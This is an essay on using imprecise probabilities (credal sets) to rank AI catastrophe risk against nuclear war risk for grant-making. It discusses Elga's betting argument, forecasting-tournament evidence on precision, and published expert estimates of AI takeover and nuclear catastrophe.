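# Ranking AI and nuclear risk with imprecise probabilities: incomparability and cluelessness

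## Credences, sets of probabilities and the ranking of causes

Cause prioritisation means comparing large problems by how much good extra money or labour would do on each. Much of the philosophical writing about it concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they help most. Two of the problems its donors weigh are the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe and the risk of nuclear war. A funder with a single grant has to put one of them first, which requires some view of how likely each catastrophe is and how much difference the grant would make.

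The evidence about nuclear risk differs in kind from the evidence about AI risk. Nuclear risk has a historical record, though a thin one. States have used nuclear weapons in one war, in 1945, and several crises and false alarms since then have come close to starting another nuclear war, the best known being the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. An analyst can reason from how often such events happen, but no past event settles whether a full nuclear exchange would end civilisation. AI has a record of harmful incidents too, but they are much further from a global catastrophe, and estimates of that risk rest mainly on expert judgement and on arguments about how future systems will behave. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, reports a Delphi study with 272 participants, a survey in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers.

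Risk analysts already treat counted frequencies and expert judgement differently. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), frequencies cannot express uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and risk scientists often use subjective probabilities or ranges of probabilities for it. The paper also recommends that analysts state what knowledge an estimate rests on and how strong that knowledge is, which a bare "10%" does not show.

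### The basic terms

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. The 2025 essay *Should you go with your best guess?* uses "credence" to mean the weight someone gives to a possibility, on grounds of plausibility, when deciding what to do. It distinguishes this weight from the odds at which a person would bet and from the figure they would report to others.

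A probability function consistently assigns a number between 0 and 1 to everything that might be true. The expected value of an option under a given probability function is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A ticket that pays £100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £10. In symbols, if option *f* yields value *f*(*s*) in state *s* of the world, its expected value under *p* is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *f*(*s*) over all states.

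A credal set is a set of probability functions that represents a person's state of belief when no single function does. Many authors call it a "representor". If someone knows nothing about a coin's bias, the set might contain a function for every probability of heads from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee, where each function represents one member's opinions and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs.

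Impartial good is the total value of all consequences, no matter whom they affect, where or when. By this standard, saving a life on another continent in 2100 counts as much as saving a life next door today. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, writes about donors who care only about impartial good. Real funders often care about other things too, such as a tie to a particular charity, and he allows that these can be good reasons for giving less effectively.

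Discussions of existential catastrophe usually start from Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. It covers outcomes that wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A nuclear war that killed a billion people, and from which civilisation then recovered, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The details remain in dispute. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, for example, Greaves (2023) asks whether the definition should depend on lost potential or on lost expected value. A funder needs some such definition before comparing the two causes, because one who counts only existential catastrophes must multiply the probability of nuclear war by the probability that civilisation never recovers from it.

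### One number, a distribution and a set

Suppose that avoiding an AI catastrophe this century is worth 1,000,000 units of impartial good, and that a grant for AI safety would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The expected value of the grant is the funder's credence in the catastrophe × 1/10,000 × 1,000,000, or one unit per percentage point of credence.

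A funder with a precise credence of 10% has an easy sum to do. The grant is worth 10 units.

A funder might instead think that the catastrophe has some objective chance, but not know what it is. Suppose this funder gives a weight of 25% to a chance of 2%, 55% to a chance of 10%, and 20% to a chance of 20%. The weighted average of the three chances is 0.5% + 5.5% + 4%, or 10%. The expected value of the grant is therefore again 10 units, the same as with a flat 10%, even though spreading belief over several chances looks more modest.

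The spread of a distribution over chances does affect learning. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair keeps a credence of 0.5 in heads after seeing one toss land heads. Someone who started with belief spread evenly over every possible bias also begins at 0.5, but moves to two thirds after the same toss. Defenders of precise probabilities use this difference in stability to answer the complaint that a single number doesn't show how little evidence supports it. But a distribution over chances always has an average, which is an ordinary precise credence.

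A third funder has read arguments that the catastrophe has a probability of about 2% and arguments that it has a probability of about 20%, and can find no grounds for weighting them against each other. A credal set represents this funder's belief. It contains probability functions for every credence from 2% to 20%, with no weights on them. The calculation therefore gives a set of expected values for the grant, from 2 units under the lowest function to 20 under the highest. To reduce the set to one figure, the funder would have to average the values, which requires weights.

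Equal weights are less neutral than they look, because they give different answers depending on how the range is written. If the weight is spread evenly over the percentages from 2 to 20, the average is 11%. The same range can be written as "one in 5" to "one in 50", and if the weight is spread evenly over the numbers from 5 to 50, the average probability is about 5.1%. The grant is worth 11 units on the first calculation and about 5 on the second, though the evidence is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the general point from a 2014 paper by Chandler that an even distribution over a quantity X is not even over 1/X, although the two describe the same thing.

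A wide range of possible chances does not require a wide credal set. Vallinder illustrates this in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* with an example from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn holds coins of unknown bias, but each coin biased towards heads is paired with one that has exactly the opposite bias. Someone draws a coin at random. Its chance of landing heads could be anything, yet the right credence in heads is 0.5, because every way of spreading belief over the biases that respects the pairing averages out to one half. The credence is precise because we know how the urn was filled. Without such knowledge, as with an urn of black and white marbles in an undisclosed ratio, any single credence goes beyond the evidence on Joyce's view. The funder's question about AI is more like the marbles, because nobody knows of a pairing, or any other symmetry, that would link the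 optimistic arguments to the pessimistic ones.

Having a credal set is different from having a precise credence that is hard to identify. A person might have a credence of exactly 10% but, on introspection, be able to report only "somewhere between 8 and 12". That person has one correct expected value to work from but has trouble finding it. The third funder has no precise credence to find. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), Levi complained that Bayesians, who hold that rational belief takes the form of precise probabilities, often confuse trouble identifying a precise credence with the different claim that a judgement ought to be indeterminate.

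Not everyone accepts that a rational person can be in the third funder's position. Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that perfectly rational agents always have precise credences. The linguist Daniel Lassiter would replace sets of probabilities with distributions over probabilities, partly because distributions give a more believable account of learning.

### The likelier catastrophe and the better grant

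A funder can judge correctly which catastrophe is more probable and still fund the work that does less good. Suppose the funder's credence in a nuclear catastrophe is 3% under every function in the set. This is a simplification, since the historical record does not fix a single number either. Suppose also that the loss is the same 1,000,000 units, and that a grant for nuclear work removes one five-thousandth of the risk, twice the share that the AI grant removes. The nuclear grant is then worth 0.03 × 1/5,000 × 1,000,000, or 6 units.

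If the credence in an AI catastrophe is between 3% and 6%, AI is the likelier catastrophe but the nuclear grant is better. At 5%, for example, the nuclear grant is better by 6 units to 5. The AI grant is better only when the credence exceeds 6%.

The share of risk that a grant removes is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself. Mogensen holds that there is no good evidence that efforts to reduce extinction risk, including spreading awareness of the dangers of AI, achieve their ultimate aims, and he does not expect such evidence to emerge. Even whether an effort raises or lowers the risk can be unclear. *Should you go with your best guess?* considers a campaign to pause AI development, which might give safety research time to catch up or might hold back careful developers while reckless ones continue. A funder could therefore have a precise credence in the catastrophe and still need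 a set of probability functions to represent their uncertainty about how a grant would affect it.

### Incomparable and equal

The AI grant is worth anywhere from 2 to 20 units and the nuclear grant is worth 6, so the credal set does not rank them. The AI grant has the higher expected value under every function with a credence in AI catastrophe above 6%, and the lower expected value under every function with a credence below 6%. Philosophers call two options incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Here the term applies to expected values that the credal set leaves unranked. The grants would be equal only if their expected values matched under every function, but they match only when the credence is exactly 6%.

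A small improvement shows the difference between incomparability and equality. Suppose a partner organisation offers to make the nuclear grant a tenth more effective, so that it is worth 6.6 units. If the two grants had been equal before, the nuclear grant would now win. It does not, because on a large part of the set the AI grant is still worth more than 6.6. In everyday cases of equality, a small improvement is enough to decide the choice. Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good bales of hay, needs only one extra straw on either side to choose. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), remarks that people are happy to pick arbitrarily between options they know to be equally good, and that the discomfort of having no idea which option is better must come from something else.

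Two options can be comparable even if their ranges of expected value overlap. Suppose a second AI grant removes 1.1 ten-thousandths of the risk, while the first removes one ten-thousandth. The second grant's expected value ranges from 2.2 to 22 units, which overlaps almost entirely with the first grant's 2 to 20, but it is 10% better under every probability function in the set. The options therefore have to be compared under each function separately. This requires more information than a pair of ranges, and a credal set provides it by specifying which credence about AI goes with which credence about nuclear war. The ranges alone don't show, for example, whether the functions that assign the highest probability to one catastrophe also assign the highest probability to the other.

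### Where the ideas come from

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921, and Mogensen borrows his word "uncertainty" for ignorance so deep that the evidence does not warrant precise probabilities. John Maynard Keynes argued in the same year that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts. Levi began his long defence of sets of probability functions in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) and became their best-known philosophical advocate. He later wrote that declining to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. The vocabulary has since spread to machine learning, where *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) lists credal sets among the standard tools for modelling ignorance and calls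 that ignorance "Knightian".

The worry about long-run consequences developed separately. James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are clueless about the total effects of their actions, meaning that they have no justified view on which of two actions has better consequences overall. Greaves replied in 2016 that many of his cases pose no serious problem but that a harder kind remains, and suggested credal sets as one way to model it. Mogensen combined the two lines of thought and applied them to the ranking of causes. He concluded that a donor who cares only about impartial good need not prefer a charity that distributes malaria nets to one that grants wishes to sick children. He was more tentative about work on extinction risks, including AI. He doubted that such a donor would be obliged to fund it, but said the question needed further study. He did not compare one extinction risk with another.

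## Deciding whether to use a set instead of one number

Before estimating anything, an analyst has to decide whether to use a single probability for each catastrophe or a credal set. The ranking in the running example, whose figures are all illustrative, depends on that decision. A funder with a credence of 10% in an AI catastrophe should prefer the AI grant, by 10 units to 6, but a funder whose set runs from 2% to 20% has no ranking.

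### The case for a set

Elga opposes using sets of probabilities, but he gives one of the clearest illustrations of their appeal. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How probable is it that the next object will be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on what such people carry, and the situation has no symmetry to reason from. Answers of 18%, 54% and 91% all seem unfounded, and a faster computer or a cleverer reasoner would do no better, because the problem is the evidence. Elga also takes more realistic examples from other philosophers, including the probability of a nuclear attack on an American city this century.

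The evidence does not favour 54% over 50% or 60%, so any single credence goes beyond it, as with the urn of marbles in an undisclosed ratio. Joyce, whom Elga quotes, concludes that we should keep every credence function that the evidence does not exclude. Joyce also thinks precise credences are psychologically unrealistic, but his main point is that they would be a mistake even for someone capable of having them.

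Plentiful evidence can cause the same problem as scarce evidence if it conflicts, as it does in the cases that interest Greaves. The arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated, for example, lack the symmetry that justifies a credence of 50% in a coin landing heads. They rest on different considerations, with no agreed way to weigh them against each other, and she denies that two inconclusive cases justify a credence of 50%. She suggests that if the evidence supports several credence functions equally, a rational person stays neutral and keeps them all. Arguments about AI seem similar. Pessimists point to the difficulty of controlling systems more capable than their makers, and optimists point to engineers' record of fixing faults as a technology matures.

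Defenders of single numbers can accept much of this. Elga requires precise credences but allows that the same evidence may permit several of them. Two funders could then read the same arguments and arrive at 5% and 15% without either making a mistake. Greaves mentions another view, in which the evidence requires one particular credence but nobody can know which. Neither view does much to help a funder who sees that 5% and 15% are equally defensible and wants a reason to act on one of them.

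### Averaging over the set

The obvious compromise is to take a weighted average of the members of the set. If the funder gives the 2% estimate a weight of 75% and the 20% estimate a weight of 25%, the average is 6.5%, and the AI grant ranks higher, with 6.5 units to the nuclear grant's 6. If the weights are 80% and 20% instead, the average is 5.6% and the nuclear grant ranks higher.

A funder with a reason to choose 75 over 80 would not have needed the set. Defenders of sets therefore say that averaging only moves the arbitrary choice from the credence to the weights. Spreading belief over several weightings repeats the problem, because the resulting average depends on another arbitrary choice of weights.

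People who favour a single number can accept all of this and still average. In their view, a person's weights record what that person thinks after considering everything, and the evidence need not dictate them. They can also point out that sets have exact limits. If the evidence is too weak to distinguish 10% from 11%, it is presumably too weak to distinguish a set that starts at 2% from one that starts at 1.5%. Defenders of sets admit that any precise limits are partly arbitrary (the next section covers how to choose them), but they think a single number is more arbitrary still. They also don't think a single number is justified just because everyone can produce one under pressure. A forced guess may reflect bias as easily as insight, and a person can give one without believing it.

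### Elga's two bets

Elga argues against sets by asking how someone with a credal set should act when offered two bets, one immediately after the other, on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, will learn nothing between them, and cares only about money, valuing each extra dollar equally.

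If the credence in H is *x*, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*x* dollars and bet B has an expected value of 25*x* − 10 dollars. The two values always add up to $5, because one bet wins $15 and the other loses $10 whether or not H is true.

| Credence in H | Bet A | Bet B | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.50 | −7.50 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
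| 0.8 | −5 | 10 | 5 |

Bet A is worth taking at any credence below 0.6, and bet B at any credence above 0.4. Every precise credence meets at least one of those conditions, so someone with a precise credence never has reason to refuse both.

Now suppose the person's credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Some functions in the set favour accepting bet A and others favour refusing it, and the same is true of bet B. Many of the rules philosophers have proposed for sets are permissive, meaning they allow any option that at least one function in the set favours. Under such a rule, the person may refuse bet A and then refuse bet B, and so get nothing, even though accepting both would have guaranteed $5. Elga takes it as obvious that no perfectly rational person would refuse both, and admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

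Some defenders of sets disagree. Levi accepted the consequence because he thought it too rigid to demand that a person's choices at different times all fit the same probability function. Teddy Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1 to 2. Seidenfeld didn't know whether the definition was right, but he was sure that cowards may be rational.

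### Replies to the bets

A defender of sets who agrees that refusing both bets is foolish needs a rule that forbids it. One rule that would work is to bet as though one's credence were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. But a ticket paying $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45, and anyone who thinks the evidence is too thin to justify an exact credence should also doubt that it justifies an exact price. Another proposal is that refusing bet A narrows the person's credences to between 60% and 80%, which makes bet B attractive. Elga objects that people would then become more confident of rain by choosing to put on a poncho.

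A more promising reply is to assess whole plans, of which the person has four: refuse both bets, take only A, take only B, or take both. Taking both is worth $5 more than refusing both under every function in the set, so even a permissive rule excludes refusing both. It allows the other three, since taking only A is best if the credence is below 0.4, taking only B is best if it is above 0.6, and taking both is best in between. A closely related reply is that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if each choice is rational, so refusing either bet is permissible by itself but refusing both is not.

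Elga answers both replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and has a wide credal set for rain. In one situation, she has refused bet A and is now offered bet B. In another, she is offered only bet B. If plans or sequences matter, she is permitted to refuse bet B in the second situation but not in the first, even though its possible payoffs and her beliefs about the weather are the same in both. Elga says that a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors. Some theorists disagree because they think people who keep to their plans get more of what they want.

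Sally's case is awkward for anyone who wants a rule for isolated choices. It has less force against a foundation that decides all its grants for the year together, or that publishes its criteria in January and has grantees who rely on them. Such a foundation has ordinary reasons to keep to a plan, and Elga allows that the objection does not apply to someone who minds breaking a plan.

Mahtani (2016) shows in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that a stricter rule, maximin, also escapes the argument. Maximin picks the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. Someone who follows it and has accepted bet A will accept bet B too, since holding both guarantees $5, while holding A alone could have an expected value as low as −$5. If they have refused bet A, they will refuse bet B, whose expected value could be as low as −$7.50. Someone who foresees these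 responses is choosing between both bets and neither, and so takes both. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the rule escapes his criticism, but adds that it has a drawback: it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

Defenders of permissive rules cannot give the same reply, because those rules leave the second choice open and the person cannot predict it. Mahtani thinks the reply fails even for maximin. In her view, people with imprecise credences typically bet unsteadily. When offered a ticket on rain at a middling price, they waver, and something trivial may decide whether they accept. If so, they cannot predict what they will do about bet B. She finds that the replies about plans and sequences still work despite this problem, though their defenders must still respond to the case of Sally.

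Others are more optimistic about sets. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with credal sets can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (Chandler, 2014) finds that at least one model of imprecise belief satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, though not all do.

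The bets make trouble for a person who applies a permissive rule one choice at a time, without looking ahead. They don't show that a single decision between two grants requires a precise credence. Even a funder who accepts Elga's conclusion learns only that some precise credence is required, and still has to choose between 5.6% and 6.5%. (Other arguments from sequences of choices, including money pumps, come up later, with the tests for incomparability.)

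### What forecasting tournaments show

Another objection is that vague probabilities waste information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. One type of question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

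The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. They then made each forecast less precise by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into a few categories and replacing the forecast with the midpoint of its category. With three equal categories, 70% and 95% both became 83.3%. The categories imitated the language of intelligence reports, from seven grades of likelihood down to the two categories implied by phrases such as "we judge". The table gives the average increase in error.

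| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, official US definitions | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven, equal widths | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the best 2% of participants each year. Their percentage increases in error look large partly because their errors were already small. The median increases were much lower, at 142% for two categories and 10% for seven equal ones. Still, coarsening reduced every group's accuracy, and it reduced the best forecasters' accuracy most. Friedman makes the case at greater length in his book *War and Chance*.

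The results for improbable events matter most to a funder concerned with catastrophes, but they are less clear. Among forecasts of 14% or less, rounding to seven equal categories raised the average error across all forecasters by 3.4% but slightly lowered the median error. On a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median. Rounding still made superforecasters less accurate in this range on nearly every measure. Fine distinctions between small probabilities therefore seem to be informative when skilled forecasters make them, but perhaps not otherwise.

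The experiment also tests credal sets only indirectly, because it replaced one precise number with another, on the assumption that a range conveys the same expectation as its midpoint. Defenders of sets reject that assumption, since someone whose set runs from 67% to 100% is not forecasting 83.3%. The study does show that people who hold an informative number lose information by making it less precise, which is a good reason not to widen a range just out of modesty.

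It is harder to say how far the result extends to unprecedented events. Tournament questions have to resolve, and forecasters answered these an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Friedman and colleagues found that precision helped at both short and longer horizons within their data, but say they cannot speak to forecasts several years ahead. Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the study, has written that the accuracy of experts' predictions in his earlier research fell towards chance about five years out. Neither an AI catastrophe nor a full nuclear exchange has ever occurred, so nobody has an accuracy score for forecasting either.

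One answer is that every event is unique in some respect. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note the argument that whether an event counts as unique depends on which cases one compares it with. Gregory Lewis, a physician and effective altruism writer, argues in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that political forecasts involve the same kind of guesswork as questions about the far future. A forecaster asked in 2019 whether Mick Mulvaney would survive the year as White House chief of staff could look up how long such officials usually last. But if the press then reported that he was on shaky ground, the forecaster would have no table showing whether to raise a 10% estimate that he would leave to 11% or to 67%. Forecasters' estimates still do better than chance.

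The analogy gives some support to precise estimates of near-term steps, such as whether a particular state will test a weapon this year, but much less to an estimate of catastrophe over a century. Mulvaney's forecasters had often seen officials leave after bad press, and had learned from being wrong. A funder who expects similar success on AI needs a view on how well such skill transfers, and tournaments have not measured that.

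### Fragile best guesses

Lewis thinks the sense of being out of one's depth is genuine, but that sets are the wrong way to represent it. He would keep a single best guess and add how resilient it is, meaning how little one would expect it to change with more thought or evidence. A 50% credence that a well-tested coin will land heads is resilient. The same credence that it is now morning in a town one has never heard of is fragile, because a minute's research would probably move it close to 0% or 100%. Someone who has to bet immediately would treat the two credences the same way, but the fragile one may be worth investigating before betting.

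In the running example, suppose a month's study would leave the funder whose credence is 10% equally likely to end up at 5% or 15%. At 5% the funder would switch to the nuclear grant, worth 6 units, and at 15% they would choose the AI grant, worth 15. The funder therefore expects 10.5 units after the study, half a unit more than by acting now, so the study is worthwhile if it costs less than half a unit. If the study could move the estimate only to 8% or 12%, it would be worth nothing to this decision, because the AI grant would be better either way.

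Lewis objects that a single function in a set can block a ranking, however many others support it. He considers this the wrong standard when the question is which option is better on balance. He also objects that evidence may not remove the disagreement. Suppose a set contains a function for every degree of confidence that a coin is biased towards tails. After a long run of heads, some functions will still assign a high probability to that bias because their starting probability was so high. A funder could leave out such functions from the start, but Lewis finds it ad hoc to select functions by how readily they would change.

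His main claim is that people usually have some idea which members of the set are more plausible. He might think that the chance of rain tomorrow could be 5% or 70%, yet still find one figure more reasonable than the other. Using a set discards such impressions, which a distribution would record, if imperfectly. He concedes that if someone has no idea how plausible the members are relative to one another, then declining to rank the options when the members give different rankings "seems a rational response".

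The choice between a set and one number depends largely on whether a funder can tell which estimates have the stronger arguments for the risk in question. A funder who finds the arguments for a 20% risk clearly weaker than those for a 2% risk should at least narrow the range, because an unweighted set would discard that information. But if they have studied both and still can't say which are stronger, they gain nothing from writing down weights. The case for a set is therefore stronger for AI than for nuclear risk, where funders can compare the estimates with the historical record.

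### When the choice makes no difference

Before trying to resolve the dispute, a funder can often find out whether it matters by varying the doubtful figures across every combination of values that seems defensible and checking whether the ranking changes. Lewis recommends much the same exercise, called sensitivity analysis, to people who use single numbers.

In the example, the AI grant ranks above the nuclear grant when the credence is above 6%. If the funder could defend only credences between 8% and 20%, the AI grant would rank higher under every function in the set. It would also rank higher under any best guess or weighted average from that range, so the funder could fund AI work without deciding whether to use a set or one number.

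The test is reliable only if it includes every figure that is open to doubt. Suppose the AI grant might remove one twenty-thousandth of the risk instead of one ten-thousandth. At a credence of 8% it would then be worth 4 units, less than the nuclear grant's 6, and the two grants would be equal at 12%. A range of 8% to 20% would no longer determine which grant is better. The original range of 2% to 20% fails the test even without doubt about the size of the reduction, because it includes 6%, the credence at which the grants are equal under the original estimate. This funder therefore does have to choose between a set and a single number.

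## Setting the ranges for AI risk, nuclear risk and the work on each

The range of 2% to 20% for an AI catastrophe has so far been an assumption. A funder who wants a defensible range can start from dozens of published figures, but most of them are probabilities of different events. One forecaster gives the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and another gives the chance that it takes control of the world within a year. The events in nuclear forecasts range from one weapon killing a thousand people to a war permanently ending civilisation.

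*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates some of these questions. A disaster that kills billions is not extinction if anyone survives, and civilisation can collapse without humanity dying out. A probability of extinction is also uninformative without a time limit. If the funder cares about existential catastrophes before 2100, in Bostrom's sense (which is broader than extinction), most published figures need some adjustment before they can help to set a range.

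### Published estimates for AI

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI (about 50%, with no stated time limit), and Marcus Williams of OpenAI (70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown).

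In November, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, estimated the probability of an AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth and no human can stop them. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die as a result. When Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him about the next 6 to 12 months, he answered that the danger over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the risk over three years at nearly 50% if AI companies take no preventive steps. Christiano's event is broader than Hubinger's, because a takeover that nobody could ever reverse would probably be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived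 it.

Surveys show whether such views are common. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a standing panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's earlier study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The last row of the table comes from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, as reported in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

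| Respondents | Event | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Concerned experts in the collaboration | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
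| Sceptics in the collaboration | The same | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | 5% from all causes, about 3 points of it from AI |

The adversarial collaboration's definition of catastrophe is the closest to what the funder is asking about. It covers extinction and any collapse that holds the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for a million years, but not a takeover that leaves a large, prosperous population powerless. The 2026 panel's event is further from the funder's question because nine tenths of humanity might survive it and recover, and because a bloodless takeover would not count. The 2% and the 10% could therefore each be too high or too low for an existential catastrophe.

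The panel is also far less worried about the near term than Christiano. Its median expert gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 even with rapid progress, and 0.08% with slow progress. Christiano's estimate is for a takeover rather than a catastrophe, but his 10% over one year is consistent with the panel's 1% over several years only if most takeovers would not cause a catastrophe.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard on AI risk, the audience answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers, and its median was about 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection. A low threshold for catastrophe can also make figures look alarming. In the Delphi study, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the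 risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a catastrophe meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

### A nuclear war that most people survive

Most published estimates imply that some use of nuclear weapons this century is fairly likely. *Nuclear weapons*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects eight estimates made since 2000. They cover events ranging from a detonation that kills at least one person to a war that kills a million, and give annual probabilities of 0.28% to 2.21%. Over the rest of the century, these add up to between 19% and 82%. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026) points out that even an annual chance of one in a thousand adds up. Over a hundred years, it comes to about 9.5%.

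People in the middle of a crisis have given much higher figures. Bunn's lecture slides cite President Kennedy's guess of a one in three chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a 2022 estimate by US agencies that Putin was 50% likely to use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. To use such figures, a funder also has to estimate how often such crises will occur.

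In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 skilled forecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5% and the forecasters' was 1%. Ten million people is a little over 0.1% of the world's population, so a war could easily pass that threshold without threatening humanity's survival.

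The figures for an existential catastrophe are far lower. 80,000 Hours reports estimates from 0.005% to 1% over the next hundred years and gives its own as about 0.01%. It also puts the chance of some nuclear war in that period at 20–50%. Its own two figures imply that only one nuclear war in 2,000 to 5,000 would be existential, while the highest published estimate, 1%, would imply one in 20 to one in 50. Estimates of existential risk differ by a factor of 200 and the estimates of war by a factor of about four, so people disagree more about what a war would do than about whether one will happen.

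Much of that disagreement concerns nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their co-authors modelled an exchange of a hundred small warheads between India and Pakistan and found that temperatures would fall by 1 to 2°C for three to ten years. A team at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, modelled the same exchange and found a drop of at most half a degree, mostly near the poles. 80,000 Hours thinks each group makes plausible criticisms of the other. It also suspects that their backgrounds and sources of funding bias them in opposite directions, so a funder can't simply side with the more neutral group.

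Famine on that scale could kill billions, but *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* argues that some people would survive. After a reader objected, its author agreed to make clear that the claim covers only present arsenals. States hold about 12,000 warheads today, down from some 70,000 in 1986, and could build more. A reply to *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* accepts that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but argues that most of the existential risk comes from its indirect effects. A war that wrecked the nuclear powers could end international cooperation and release stocks of bioweapons just as the defences against them failed. If that is right, models of soot and harvests leave out most of the risk the funder wants to estimate.

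Few exercises have asked the same people about both risks. The best known is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Its figures are now old, but they show that the ranking of the two risks can depend on the outcome being forecast. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 4% for nuclear weapons and about 2% for AI. For extinction, it was 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.38% for AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, with roughly ten percentage points from AI and a tenth of a point from nuclear war.

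A newer comparison doesn't use probabilities. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, reports that a commission of 37 experts for the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked nuclear war and malicious use of AI highest among 17 threats to health, based on years of healthy life lost between 2025 and 2100. That measure gives full weight to a war that humanity survives and none to the people who would have lived after 2100, so it is a poor guide for someone concerned with existential catastrophe.

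### Other people's numbers and one person's set

A credal set represents the probabilities that one person's evidence supports. The quickest way to build one would be to include everything between the lowest and highest respectable estimates, but that range measures how much the experts disagree. If every expert said 5% because each had copied the first to answer, the range would shrink to a single figure without the evidence being any better.

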